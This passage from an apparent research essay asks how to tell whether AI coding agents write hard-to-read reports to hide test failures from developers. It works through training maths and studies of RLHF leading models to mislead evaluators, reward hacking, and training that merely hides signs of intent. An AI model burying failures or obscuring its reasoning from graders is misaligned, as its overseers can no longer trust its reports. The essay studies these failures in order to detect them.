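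An agent that needs approval might also provide a complete log to look thorough, rather than to hide failures. The evaluator can test this with logs in which every test passes but three lines each report a renamed test. The developer has no reason to refuse the change over a new test name, so the agent has no reason to hide it. The clear version lists the three renamed tests at the top.

Suppose the approval incentive raises the share of bare logs from 20% to 45% even with these harmless facts. Then 25 of the original 42 points probably come from the agent trying to look thorough or something similar, and hiding failures could explain only the other 17. The margin of error on those 17 points is about 18, because the calculation now uses four groups and each adds error. Before concluding that the agent was hiding anything, the evaluator would need about 400 cases in each group, which would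 halve the margin to 9 points.

### Experiments with language models

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have fixed the true content and let a language model choose only how hard it is to read. In the closest experiments, models can also change the content.

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a number between 0 and 1 and asked them to send a message about it. The receiver wanted to estimate the number correctly, but the model's payoff was highest if the estimate was too high by a set amount, called the bias. In theory, such a sender should name only a range that contains the number. With the largest bias, 0.12, even the most informative message in equilibrium would reveal only which of two ranges contained the number.

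The models were much more open than that. They typically stated the number plus their bias, so a model that saw 0.40 and had a bias of 0.12 would report 0.52. A receiver who had learned the pattern could subtract the 0.12. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

The models may have been capable of vaguer messages than they sent. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many ranges the theory called for, the models with stronger reasoning named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the others almost never did. So if an agent's reports are equally clear whether or not it benefits from hiding information, the evaluator shouldn't assume that it can't hide information, because it might do so under different instructions.

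The evaluator also can't assume that a stated incentive will have no effect on a model. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets in which experts know more than their customers and can defraud them. Markets with self-interested experts reached about 31% efficiency on average. The figure rose to 88% when experts were instructed to value overall efficiency, and to 83% when they were instructed to dislike inequality. The study measured fraud and market outcomes, not how clearly the experts wrote. Before running the 100 matched cases, an evaluator could check that the promised approval changes the agent's behaviour in some other, harmless choice.

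Other experiments have studied what models leave out or make up. In *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026), models wrote job applications, insurance claims and used-car listings, and other models decided which claims were worth paying to check. The models that wrote the claims switched between fabrication, exaggeration and omission depending on what the other models could verify. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) used a game in which players who know a secret word must find the one player who doesn't, without giving the word away. The models revealed too much and usually lost. But the models tested were from early 2025 or before, and players in that game conceal the word by giving less information about it.

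Vagueness raises a similar problem with human senders. In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) let senders disclose a number from 0 to 5 as a range, so a sender with a 2 could truthfully say that it was between 2 and 5. Naive receivers tended to guess the middle of the range, in this case 3.5. Reading the message more carefully wouldn't help them, because nothing in it singles out the 2. They would have to ask why the sender chose that range. Someone who reads the whole 400-line log, by contrast, will find the failures without thinking about the agent's motives.

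The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Jin and colleagues had 68 subjects play a version of their game in which senders could choose only 1 or 20 numbers. Senders chose 20 numbers for 81.9% of the 1s and 4.6% of the 10s. A language model could play the sender, with people as receivers, since another model might easily add 20 small numbers. But the sender might know the published game and copy its results, so logs like the coding agent's would probably make a better test.

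If researchers use a program as the receiver, they also need to check that it reads the messages correctly, or they may blame the sender for the program's errors. Hasani Balyani and colleagues first used a program that took the first number in each message as the sender's estimate. In one set of 200 messages, GPT-5.5 usually named the correct range out of seven, but the program read "Interval 7" as the number 7 and took the start of a stated range as the whole answer. It therefore scored the messages as though they distinguished only two ranges. After the researchers corrected the program, the measured information rose from 0.17 to 0.54 on a scale where 1 means full disclosure.

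## Whether optimisation pressure can stand in for intent

Agent A sends the bare log whether or not it gains from the developer missing the failures, so it passes the intent-based test. But suppose its graders during training gave higher scores to reports when they missed the failures. Agent A would then have learned to send bare logs because long logs had kept its graders from noticing failures, even if nothing inside it now represents a reader.

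One proposal is to count a presentation habit as obfuscation if training made it common because it hindered receivers, regardless of what the system itself represents. Optimisation pressure, the tendency of training to make rewarded behaviour more frequent, would then replace intent as the criterion. This is attractive because nobody can look up what an agent wanted, but a developer can keep records of training and even repeat it.

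Training selects a habit for hindering readers only if the hindrance itself raised the reward. If graders liked long logs because they looked thorough, and the logs also happened to hide failures, training selected the habit for its length.

### Function without intention

Biologists describe deception in animals that have no intentions. Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating flashes of another genus and eat the males that respond. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, argue that something is deceptive if its function is to cause a misinformative state in another organism. A false alarm raised by mistake doesn't have that function, so it doesn't count as deception.

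Krstić extends this idea to people in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024). On this view, behaviour is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead. Its function is whatever it did in the past that helped it spread or survive. For example, women in Renaissance Venice used belladonna extract to enlarge their pupils. According to Krstić, large pupils looked attractive because they gave a false impression of sexual arousal, but the women couldn't have known that and thought large pupils were simply beautiful. Krstić calls such people deceptive but not deceitful, because they didn't intend to mislead anyone.

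A coding agent could be in much the same position. Graders might approve of bare logs because they miss the failures, without anything in the agent representing that reason. Krstić also distinguishes a behaviour's function from the benefit that follows. For the firefly, the function is misleading the male and the benefit is the meal. For the agent, the function would be hindering the graders and the benefit would be their approval. So the evaluator has to show not only that training favoured bare logs because they won approval, but also that they won it by hindering the graders.

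The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave an influential definition that uses benefits instead of functions. As Artiga and Paternotte reconstruct it, a signal is deceptive if it carries misinformation and senders systematically use it to their own benefit and the receiver's cost. The information that a message m carries about a state q is:

I(m, q) = log₂(P(q given m) / P(q))

The message carries misinformation if it makes the true state less probable or a false one more probable.

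This definition gives an odd result for the log. In the earlier example, half of all test runs contain one failure, which could be anywhere in the log's 400 lines. If this run is one of them, the complete log raises the probability of a failure from 0.5 to 1, so it carries 1 bit of correct information and no misinformation. But a developer who stops after reading 40 clean lines should raise the probability that everything passed from 0.5 to about 0.53, even though a test failed. The definition counts this as about 0.08 bits of misinformation, but only if we treat those 40 lines as the message instead of the whole log.

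Artiga and Paternotte reject the requirement that deception benefit the sender and harm the receiver, though they accept that it usually does both. This disagreement matters less for AI training, because training favours a habit only if it has some advantage in reward.

Their later account, in *Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023), fits hard-to-read messages less well. On this account, a deceptive trait works by partly copying something else, as a stick insect copies a branch. A failure printed in the same format as the passes around it might qualify, since the account covers moths that match their background. But the account excludes disruptive coloration, which makes an animal's outline hard to see without copying anything, and tangled sentences and scattered caveats are more like that. The proposal should therefore borrow the idea of a function from these accounts but require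 that the function be to hinder the reader, which needn't involve causing a false belief.

### AI definitions that leave out intent

In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton and colleagues (2021) adapted a definition of deception from biological research on animal signals. Under this definition, a signal is deceptive if the receiver's response benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if the signal meant a certain thing, but that thing isn't true. They added that withholding a signal can also be deceptive, because people expect an AI to cooperate with them.

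Kenton and colleagues treat an untrue statement as a mistake rather than deception if the AI gains nothing from it. They suggest measuring benefit by the AI's training objective, which is easier than measuring an animal's evolutionary fitness because developers choose the objective. But an error can also earn a reward by luck, so a benefit on one occasion doesn't show that training produced the behaviour.

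Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than saying what is true, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. An AI meets this definition if it regularly behaves in ways that people would call deceptive in a human, whether or not it has beliefs or goals.

A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), deals directly with lucky errors. A model might invent a reference that happens to please a user, and the survey doesn't count this as deception. It counts false information as strategic if it has three observable features:

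- The model produces it more often when it is more useful to the model.
- It recurs in similar situations and strengthens over time.
- Controlled experiments show that it changes what the receiver believes and does, to the model's benefit.

This comes close to the proposal, because selection should produce a habit that strengthens when it benefits the agent. But agent A sends bare logs on every run, so it lacks the first feature. If training had rewarded bare logs for hiding failures, and the agent had then extended the habit to clean runs, a test of its current behaviour could miss the habit's origin.

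The survey's approach also depends partly on mental states. Its formal definition compares the receiver's belief with the signaller's, so an evaluator still needs some idea of what the model believes. Its entry on obfuscation describes models that "deliberately mislead users" with polished, technical content that conceals misinformation. The word "deliberately" reintroduces intent, and the entry doesn't cover a log in which every line is true.

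### Errors that pay

Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that definitions based on behaviour often fail to separate deception from error. In one example, Mary's phone shows the wrong date, so she believes it is Tuesday when it is Monday. When John mocks her for getting the day wrong, she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe it is Tuesday too. Mary has caused a false belief that serves her goal of not being mocked, but she has only made a mistake.

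In his example with a language model, the model has learned from internet forums that a seahorse emoji exists, though it doesn't. When a user asks for a source, the model links to one of the forum posts and the user is convinced. If the model's goal is positive feedback, the user's false belief serves that goal, even though the model answered in line with what it represents as true.

Mary's case is easy to judge by its selection history. Nothing made her show people wrong dates because wrong dates mislead them, so the resulting false belief is an accident. The seahorse answer is harder to judge because we need to know how the model came to give it. If the model copied the claim from forums, training didn't select the answer for misleading anyone. But if the model gave the answer only occasionally at first, and users who didn't know better rewarded it until it became common, training did select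 it for misleading people, even though the model represents it as true.

A selection history separates deception from accidental errors, but not from errors that training has rewarded. Thormann would not count the rewarded errors as strategic deception, because feedback might reinforce falsehoods, or make a model agree with users, without the model wanting anyone to believe anything in particular.

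His own definition replaces human beliefs and desires with simpler internal states that work together to guide behaviour. Even a thermostat has such states in a very limited form. A system strategically deceives someone if it represents a claim as false, has a desire-like state aimed at getting that person to believe the claim, and represents its own behaviour as a way to do so. Keeping the person from learning the truth also counts, so the definition could cover agent B's bare log.

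However, Thormann identifies these states by their function, which comes from what designers intended or what was useful in training, so his definition also depends on history. He asks what training selected the agent's internal states to do, while the proposal applies that question to the presentation habit.

Thormann has good reason to care about internal states, because a system that represents what its reader believes can adapt to that reader, which makes it more dangerous than one with a fixed habit. If the developer gets a search tool, agent B may find another way to hide the failures, but a system with only a selected habit will go on pasting logs. Calling both obfuscators would obscure this difference. For the selected habit, it is probably clearer to say that training favoured a form that hindered graders than that the agent hid something.

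### Incentive, selection and persistence

People often move from "training rewarded this" to "the system does this because training rewarded it". Three separate claims are involved:

- **Incentive:** the hard form earned more reward because it hindered the grader.
- **Selection:** training made the hard form more common because of that extra reward.
- **Persistence:** the habit is still there because hindering continued to pay.

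A developer can show that there was an incentive to write in a hard-to-read form by giving graders the same content in easy and hard forms and comparing the scores. Higher scores for the hard form don't prove that training selected for it, because the model may have produced it too rarely for training to reinforce, or other parts of the reward may have outweighed the advantage.

The reason training selected a habit may also not be the reason it persists. Suppose agent A learned to send bare logs because its graders often missed failures in them, and the developer then replaced the graders with a program that reads the test results directly. If the program scores both forms equally, training neither strengthens nor weakens the habit, so it may remain even though hindering the graders no longer helps to maintain it.

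Selecting against a habit may not remove it. *Evolving Deception* (2026) describes agents that evolved under selection for either deception or honesty. Selection for honesty suppressed deceptive intentions in some models, but in others some of these intentions remained. An evaluator therefore can't infer from a habit's survival that it is still useful.

The proposal requires the incentive and the selection. It doesn't seem to require persistence, since a developer who finds a habit left over from bad grading will want to know its origin even if the grading has since improved. But anyone who claims that the current graders encourage the habit needs evidence of persistence.

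### From 20% to 89%

A simple formula shows how an incentive can turn into a habit. Many developers penalise a model during training for moving too far from the version they started with. They measure the distance with the KL divergence, which is zero if the two versions give every output the same probability and grows as they differ. Training then tries to maximise:

average reward − β × KL(new version, old version)

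The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If R(y) is the reward for form y, the best possible new version gives each form this probability:

new(y) = old(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. When there are only two forms, Z cancels out and the formula is easier to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × exp(advantage/β)

The advantage is the reward for the hard form minus the reward for the clear one.

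Suppose agent A initially sends the bare log 20% of the time, so the odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Approval earns a reward of 1. The grader misses the failures and approves 70% of the time when shown the bare log, but never approves when shown the clear version, so the bare log's advantage is 0.7. If β is 0.2, optimisation multiplies the odds by exp(0.7/0.2) = exp(3.5), or about 33. This raises the odds to about 8.3, which means the agent sends the bare log 89% of the time.

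The same incentive has much less effect when the penalty is heavier. The share rises only to 50% if β is 0.5, and to 33% if β is 1. The effect also depends on the starting share. If the agent had sent the bare log once in 10,000 runs, the original settings would raise this only to about once in 300. Two developers could therefore use equally careless graders and end up with very different agents.

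Real training usually stops before reaching this optimum, and it uses only the reports the model happens to produce. The formula indicates what the pressure favours, but the actual share could be quite different.

### Retraining with a grader nobody can hinder

The rise from 20% to 89% doesn't show what the graders were rewarding. To find out, the developer can repeat the training from the earlier version with a grader who can't be hindered. This applies Ward and colleagues' behavioural test to the training rather than the agent.

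If the share stays at 20%, the original training selected the bare log for hindering. If it still reaches 89%, the graders were rewarding something else, such as length. There are also results in between:

| Source of the 0.7 advantage | After original training | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed failures only | 89% | 20% |
| Missed failures 0.4, liking for length 0.3 | 89% | 53% |
| Liking for length only | 89% | 89% |
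| Missed failures 1.0, dislike of length −0.3 | 89% | 5% |

In the last row, the graders' mistakes outweighed their dislike of length. Without those mistakes, the agent would have sent fewer bare logs than it did at the start.

When both causes contribute, percentage points are a poor way to divide the credit. In the second row, removing the hindrance lowers the share by 36 points, from 89% to 53%. But if hindering had been the only advantage, it would have raised the share from 20% to 65%, or 45 points. The size of its effect depends on what else is already pushing the share up. The reward advantages can simply be added, so it is clearer to report that hindering supplied 0.4 of the 0.7. If training came close to the optimum, a developer can estimate the remaining advantage from the shares:

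remaining advantage = β × ln(odds after retraining / starting odds)

For the second row, this gives 0.2 × ln(1.12/0.25), or about 0.3, which is the liking for length.

The new grader should differ from the old one only in being impossible to hinder. If the developer replaces human graders with a program that counts failures, they also remove the graders' preference for long reports. A habit that training selected because it made reports longer will then look as though it was selected because it hindered the graders. It is better to keep the same graders and give them a separate list of the failures with every report. They can still prefer long reports or tidy layouts, but the agent can no longer gain by making them miss a failure.

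The retraining also has to start from the version before anyone who could be hindered graded the reports. Suppose training had two stages, and graders without the list took part only in the first, which raised the share to 89%. If the developer repeats only the second stage, the share may stay at 89% however good the new grader is. The developer would then wrongly conclude that the original graders had rewarded something other than hindering.

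The developer should also repeat the original training, because two runs can differ by chance alone. Several runs with each kind of grader would show how large those differences are. The developer should then test all the resulting agents on the same set of logs containing failures, because an agent whose graders always notice failures may learn to fix more of them and so have fewer to hide in its own reports.

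Even a clear result only shows how the bare log affected the graders. The share may have risen because the log hindered graders who had two minutes for each report, while the developer who now uses the agent has a search tool and finds everything. Training would then have selected the habit because it hindered readers, even though it no longer hinders anyone. The outcome-only test can separately check whether the log hinders the developer.

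### A study of training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of pressure in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on rewards that reflect or imitate people's judgments. The researchers trained two models with about 7 billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset and the other to solve programming problems from the APPS dataset. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

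After training, the evaluators approved more of the outputs, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. The evaluators also became more likely to accept wrong outputs. In one version of the QuALITY experiment, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. In the programming experiment, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

The programs also became harder to read. Wen and colleagues found that incorrect programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that make a program easier to follow) and more complicated branching. Evaluators struggled to follow the logic and relied on writing their own tests, which the programs often passed. One incorrect program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

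No reader took part in the programming training, although the result looks like obfuscation that training selected. The model was rewarded if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because their evaluators relied on similar tests. How tangled the code is doesn't affect the test results, so unreadable code couldn't have earned more reward by hindering a reader. The loss of readability must have been a side effect of something else. Under the proposal it isn't obfuscation, although it did make the evaluators' work harder.

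The QuALITY training used reward models that scored written arguments, so a misleading argument could get a higher reward. But the trained model mostly misled people with invented or selectively chosen evidence and subtle logical errors. These are problems with the content, so presenting it more clearly wouldn't fix them.

Wen and colleagues also ran an early version of the retraining comparison. They trained models on whether the outputs were correct and had people judge outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions. The outputs became more accurate, and wrong ones misled people much less often than after the original training. This supports the view that the flawed reward caused much of the problem. But in the QuALITY version, the new reward depended only on the chosen answer, so it removed the incentive for persuasive arguments of any kind, including honest ones.

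In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reported major bugs in the original study. In the QuALITY experiments, the code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to determine the answer, and the reward models didn't see the passages at all. Because the reward model couldn't check answers and the model couldn't learn to get them right, training could reward little except sounding convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter as its answer to about 98% of questions.

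They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had stayed at about 50%. The reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. When they kept the new model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. So the cut passages explain most of the lost accuracy, but some of the original result must have come from the older model or the way it answered.

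Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three experimental settings and didn't repeat the tests with people. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was meant to reflect real graders, who can't check long documents. That is reasonable to study, but the original paper didn't describe the setup that way, and a developer would normally try to give the model the passage it is asked about.

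They also found a possible cause of the unreadable programs. The code limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense code. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a developer could by repeating the training with a higher limit. If the helper functions came back, the limit would be the likely explanation.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this study shows how much ordinary training leads models to act on it. The study is therefore weak evidence that training selects for misleading output. It is even weaker evidence that training selects for hard-to-read presentations, because the one experiment that measured readability had no reader.

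### Plans with no history

The proposal misses some deliberate obfuscation. Suppose agent B plans to hide the failures, as before, but never had a bare log approved in training. Training didn't make bare logs common, so B has no habit that training selected. The proposal therefore clears B, even though the intent-based test catches it.

Even if training selected agent B's general ability to plan, and that ability produced the log, this wouldn't show that training had favoured hindering anyone. The same ability also produces the agent's clear reports, so by this reasoning nearly everything the agent does would be a product of selection.

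The functional accounts avoid this problem by also taking intent into account. For Krstić, a person who intends to mislead is deceptive as well as deceitful. The proposal can likewise count a presentation as obfuscation if the sender chose it to hinder the reader or if training selected it because it did so. Optimisation pressure can then supplement intent but not replace it.

Selection and intent can also occur together. *Evolving Deception* categorised the intentions that agents expressed in their reflections. Under selection for deception, the share of Kimi's turns in which it set out to improve an existing deception rose to 0.9. Such an agent would meet both conditions, because selection had changed what it planned to do.

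### Habits copied from people

A model may write obscurely because people do. If a company's lawyers bury bad news in long paragraphs, a model trained to predict their documents will learn to write that way too. The lawyers may have meant to hinder readers, but the model was rewarded for predicting the next word correctly, not for confusing anyone.

The AI definitions treat imitation differently. Park and colleagues count it as a kind of deception, such as when models repeat common misconceptions. Chen and colleagues list imitation of training data among the sources of deceptive incentives. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, imitation wouldn't count as deception if we measure benefit by the text-prediction objective, because a reader's response doesn't affect how well the model predicted the words.

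Supporters of the functional view could argue that the style keeps its function when a model copies it. If long paragraphs spread among lawyers because they hid bad news, the model is copying a form that survived because it hindered readers. This argument depends largely on tracing the history of the style rather than the history of the model's habit. The proposal is about the model's training, so it should count only the history of the habit. Otherwise an evaluator would have to investigate the origins of every legal phrase the model uses.

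In the worked example, the initial 20% could be copied in this way. The proposal wouldn't count it, but would count the rise to 89% if the graders' mistakes had caused it. This distinction also matches the remedies, since a better grader would prevent the rise but not reduce the initial 20%. To reduce the copied part, the developer would have to change the training text or reward clear writing directly.

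A habit can therefore be partly copied and partly selected. If hindering alone raised the share of bare logs from 20% to 89%, roughly three-quarters of them are due to selection, though, as with the matched cases, this doesn't identify which ones.

### When nobody can retrain

Repeating the training is expensive even for small experiments. Each of Chandna and colleagues' corrected runs needed about eight A100 processors for three days, and they could do only one run at a time. Five runs with each of two graders would have taken a month. They left out a further comparison partly because their computing budget was limited. Training a leading commercial model costs far more, and outsiders can't repeat it however much they spend.

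A developer who still has the earlier version and the graders can get a rough answer without training anything. The developer generates 1,000 reports with the earlier version, of which about 200 will be bare logs, has the graders score them, and gives each report a weight of exp(R/β). If the bare logs have an advantage of 0.7 and β is 0.2, each one counts for about 33 clear reports, and together they make up 89% of the total weight. The developer then repeats the scoring with graders who have the list of failures. If the bare logs now make up only 20% of the weight, their advantage came from hindering.

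This calculation predicts what ideal training would do, so on its own it shows only that there was an incentive. The case is stronger if the developer finds that the trained model sends bare logs about 89% of the time. If it sends them only 30% of the time, either training didn't fully produce the behaviour the incentive favoured, or something else counteracted the incentive.

Comparing the model's earlier and final versions can show that the habit grew during training, but explaining why also requires the graders. With only the graders and the final version, an investigator can show that the graders reward the habit, but not that it grew. Retraining a smaller model of the same kind might help, though it may start with different habits and find different ways to score well with its graders.

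A customer who can only send the model requests has none of this evidence. They can still run the outcome-only test and the 100 matched cases, but they can't learn from either what training rewarded. An agent that sends bare logs equally often whether or not hiding something benefits it might have copied the habit, learned it from graders who preferred longer reports, or learned it from graders who missed failures. The customer could reasonably ask the developer for the graders' scores on matched reports. Without those scores, they shouldn't claim that training selected the habit because it hinders readers.

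## What happens when systems are trained against the tests

A developer who finds that an agent's reports are needlessly hard to read will want to train it to write clearer ones, and may use the test that found the problem as the reward. A test that accurately scores the reports the agent writes now can still be a bad reward, because a reward must also be accurate for the reports the agent could learn to write. Training makes the highest-scoring kinds of report more common, including any that the test scores wrongly.

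Suppose a small language model stands in for human readers, and the test converts the model's effort into minutes. Ordinary reports make up 98% of an agent's output and take both the model and developers 6 minutes to read. The other 2% use a dense notation that takes the model 1 minute and developers 15. The averages are 5.9 minutes for the model and 6.2 for developers, so the test looks accurate.

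The developer then trains the agent, subtracting one point of reward for each minute the stand-in needs. By the earlier formula, with β at 1, training multiplies the odds of the dense notation by exp(5), or about 148, so its share of reports rises from 2% to 75%. The stand-in's average falls to 2.2 minutes while the developers' average rises to 12.8, even if the agent isn't trying to fool anyone.

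### Text that suits only the stand-in

The dense notation is plausible, since Zhu and colleagues needed only a prompt to produce the compressed passages that Gemini could read but students struggled with. Adding a second language model as a reader, even one from a different company, wouldn't necessarily have exposed the problem. When GPT-5.4 compressed passages in this way, DeepSeek and Gemini models still answered questions about them with about 96% of their usual accuracy.

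A cruder check, measuring how predictable the text is to a language model, would have worked better in this case. All eight models that Zhu and colleagues tested assigned far lower probabilities to the compressed versions than to the originals. A developer could use this measure to screen for reports that no longer resemble normal writing, but it would miss a hard-to-use report written in ordinary sentences.

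### Simpler text with less in it

Training can also make text easier to read by removing content. *REPQA* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer patients' health questions in simpler language. The reward combined a standard readability formula, based on word and sentence length, with the share of words that were medical terms, and it penalised trivial answers. To check the content, the researchers had another model answer multiple-choice questions using the trained model's answer as its source.

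The training method that simplified the text the most lowered its school grade level by 41% on average and the share of medical terms by 73%. But accuracy on the multiple-choice questions often fell. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on requests for advice fell from 73.0% when the researchers simply asked for easy language to 64.8% after training. In one example about cholesterol drugs, the trained model named statins but merged the other classes of drug into one vague sentence. Training for readability doesn't always lose more content than asking for it, since Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate after training.

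The outcome-only test guards against this by excluding any alternative that lacks the same content. A developer who bases the reward on reading time alone loses that protection.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Even if the reward measures one feature correctly, training may make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by penalizing length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with a reward model that scored its answers. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score better than the others. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. At each setting, they trained four models with different random seeds to see how much the results varied by chance.

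The researchers then tested the models on multiple-choice questions and open trivia questions. On the trivia questions, the models also had to state how confident they were.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-question accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
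| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended. But at the highest setting, the models were wrong more often on open questions and more confident in their answers. Their confidence also became less reliable as a sign that they were right. The chance that a model was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. The multiple-choice results showed none of these problems.

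Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. The four models trained with the highest penalty varied a lot, and the 95% range for their accuracy on open questions was 29% to 52%. At the middle penalty setting, the changes were too small to be sure of.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias in a reward shifts the pressure of training onto another. They suggest that the length penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words and already tends to get lower scores from reward models. They didn't test this explanation directly, and it accounts for the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy.

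### Why a fixed set of reports isn't enough

Developers often check a corrected reward on a fixed set of answers, called an audit set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score based only on an audit set can always distinguish a correction that removed a bias from one that moved it elsewhere or went too far. This holds even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

Their proof constructs four cases with the same audit set, reward and correction, so all four have the same audit scores. The cases differ only in the version of the model that training starts from. Yet the correction succeeds in one case, succeeds with a side effect in another, moves the bias in a third and overcorrects in the fourth.

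A simpler example with test reports shows why the starting version matters. Suppose an agent can send a bare log, a clear report, or a clipped report that reads easily but omits an important caveat. These score 0, 1 and 1.2 points under the corrected reward. Two developers both use this reward and set β to 0.2, but their agents start with different habits.

| Form | First agent before | First agent after | Second agent before | Second agent after |
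| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare log | 79.99% | 2.6% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Clear report | 20% | 97.2% | 20% | 26.7% |
| Clipped report | 0.01% | 0.1% | 20% | 72.7% |

An audit may show that clipped reports earn slightly more reward, but both developers will get the same result. They will have to read what the trained agents write to learn that one agent is nearly always clear and the other usually drops the caveat.

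Lamparth and colleagues also prove that an evaluator can settle the question by examining the trained models' own outputs. The evaluator compares a model trained with the original reward to one trained with the corrected reward, measuring the true quality of their outputs and other unwanted features. If quality rises, the correction worked, with a side effect if another feature also changes. If quality doesn't rise and another feature changes, the bias has moved. If quality falls and the other features stay the same, the correction went too far.

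This guarantee covers only the features the evaluator tracks. It also uses averages, which can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose every report took 5 minutes to read before training. After training, the 90% with good news take 4 minutes and the 10% with test failures take 14. The average is still 5 minutes, so the evaluator should measure reports with failures separately.

Choosing the wrong comparison can also hide a problem. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction for length bias on five reward models, which are used to choose between answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation between length and reward rose slightly after the correction, from 0.103 to 0.116. Across all answers to all prompts, it fell from 0.316 to 0.037, which made the correction look successful. When the researchers used the corrected rewards to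 choose among 64 answers to each maths problem, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% for one reward model and changed by less than a percentage point for the other four. The outcome-only test avoids this mistake because it compares reports with the same content.

Such evidence is rare. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in this kind of training, and none reported enough to show that the bias had been removed rather than shifted elsewhere. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting. Another 12 reported better outputs after training but didn't track the other necessary features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of the trained models' outputs.

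### How much applies to reading time

The proofs apply to any reward that gives each output a single score, including one that subtracts points for the stand-in's reading time. Good results on a fixed set of reports therefore can't guarantee that the trained agent's own reports are easier to use. But the impossibility proof shows only that failures can occur, not how common they are.

The experiment is a looser analogy, because length isn't the same as difficulty and nobody timed readers. The training also damaged the accuracy and confidence of the answers, whereas obfuscation makes content that is already there harder to find. The researchers used only one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Their results make it plausible that a penalty on reading time would have side effects, but we can't tell from them which ones to expect.

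Reading time may also be a safer target than length, because the outcome-only test is meant to measure the time real developers need, and length is only a rough sign of whether an answer is good. If the stand-in closely matches those developers on every kind of report the agent can write, the agent has much less error to exploit during training. The agent could still make a different fact harder to find, or drop content the evaluator forgot to check.

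### Training on the intent verdict

The intent-based test depends on signs of purpose, such as an agent sending more bare logs when it benefits from hiding failures, or writing in its reasoning that the developer only skims the first screen. If the developer penalises the agent whenever the test detects intent, training will favour any change that removes those signs, and the reports may not get clearer.

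In the earlier example of 100 matched cases, the agent sent more bare logs when hiding paid. Training could remove the difference in two ways:

| Result | Bare logs when hiding pays | Bare logs when it doesn't | Difference | Total out of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 62 | 20 | 42 | 82 |
| Agent stops hiding | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Agent sends bare logs more widely | 62 | 62 | 0 | 124 |

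After either change, the agent would pass a test based on the difference. But if it now sends bare logs more widely, readers have more work than before the training. The agent is then much like agent A, with a habit that no longer depends on what it gains.

Training might even favour this worse result if the agent is still rewarded for approval. The agent could remove the difference by sending fewer bare logs when it benefits from hiding, but it would then lose approvals. If it instead sends more bare logs when it has no stake, it removes the difference without losing anything and keeps its gains from hiding. A developer can prevent this by also penalising excess cost, or by giving the graders a list of failures so that the agent no longer benefits from hiding.

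Written reasoning has a similar weakness. If the developer penalises remarks like agent B's, they will probably become rarer whether or not the agent's plans change. Kirchner and colleagues warned in 2024 that training pressure on a model's reasoning might make the model more likely to hide its intent, although they didn't test this. The developer would then lose some of the best evidence of intent and might still get equally unreadable reports.

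A model may also behave well only in situations that resemble the test. Lamparth and colleagues cite 2025 research by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training worked on prompts like those used in training, but the model still showed misaligned behaviour when it worked as an agent. If an agent has been trained on the matched cases, passing them would therefore be weak evidence of how it behaves in its ordinary work.

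If training against the intent-based test removes only the signs of intent, that failure is harder to detect than a flaw in the outcome-only test. If an agent has learned to write for the stand-in reader, a developer can time a few people and see that they are still slow to find the information. But nobody can measure intent directly, so the developer has no similar way to check whether it is still there.

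### Training for legibility

Training for readability can work, at least when the developer keeps improving the stand-in. In an early example, Kirchner and colleagues first rewarded a GPT-4-family model only for getting school maths problems right. The model began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were correct. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

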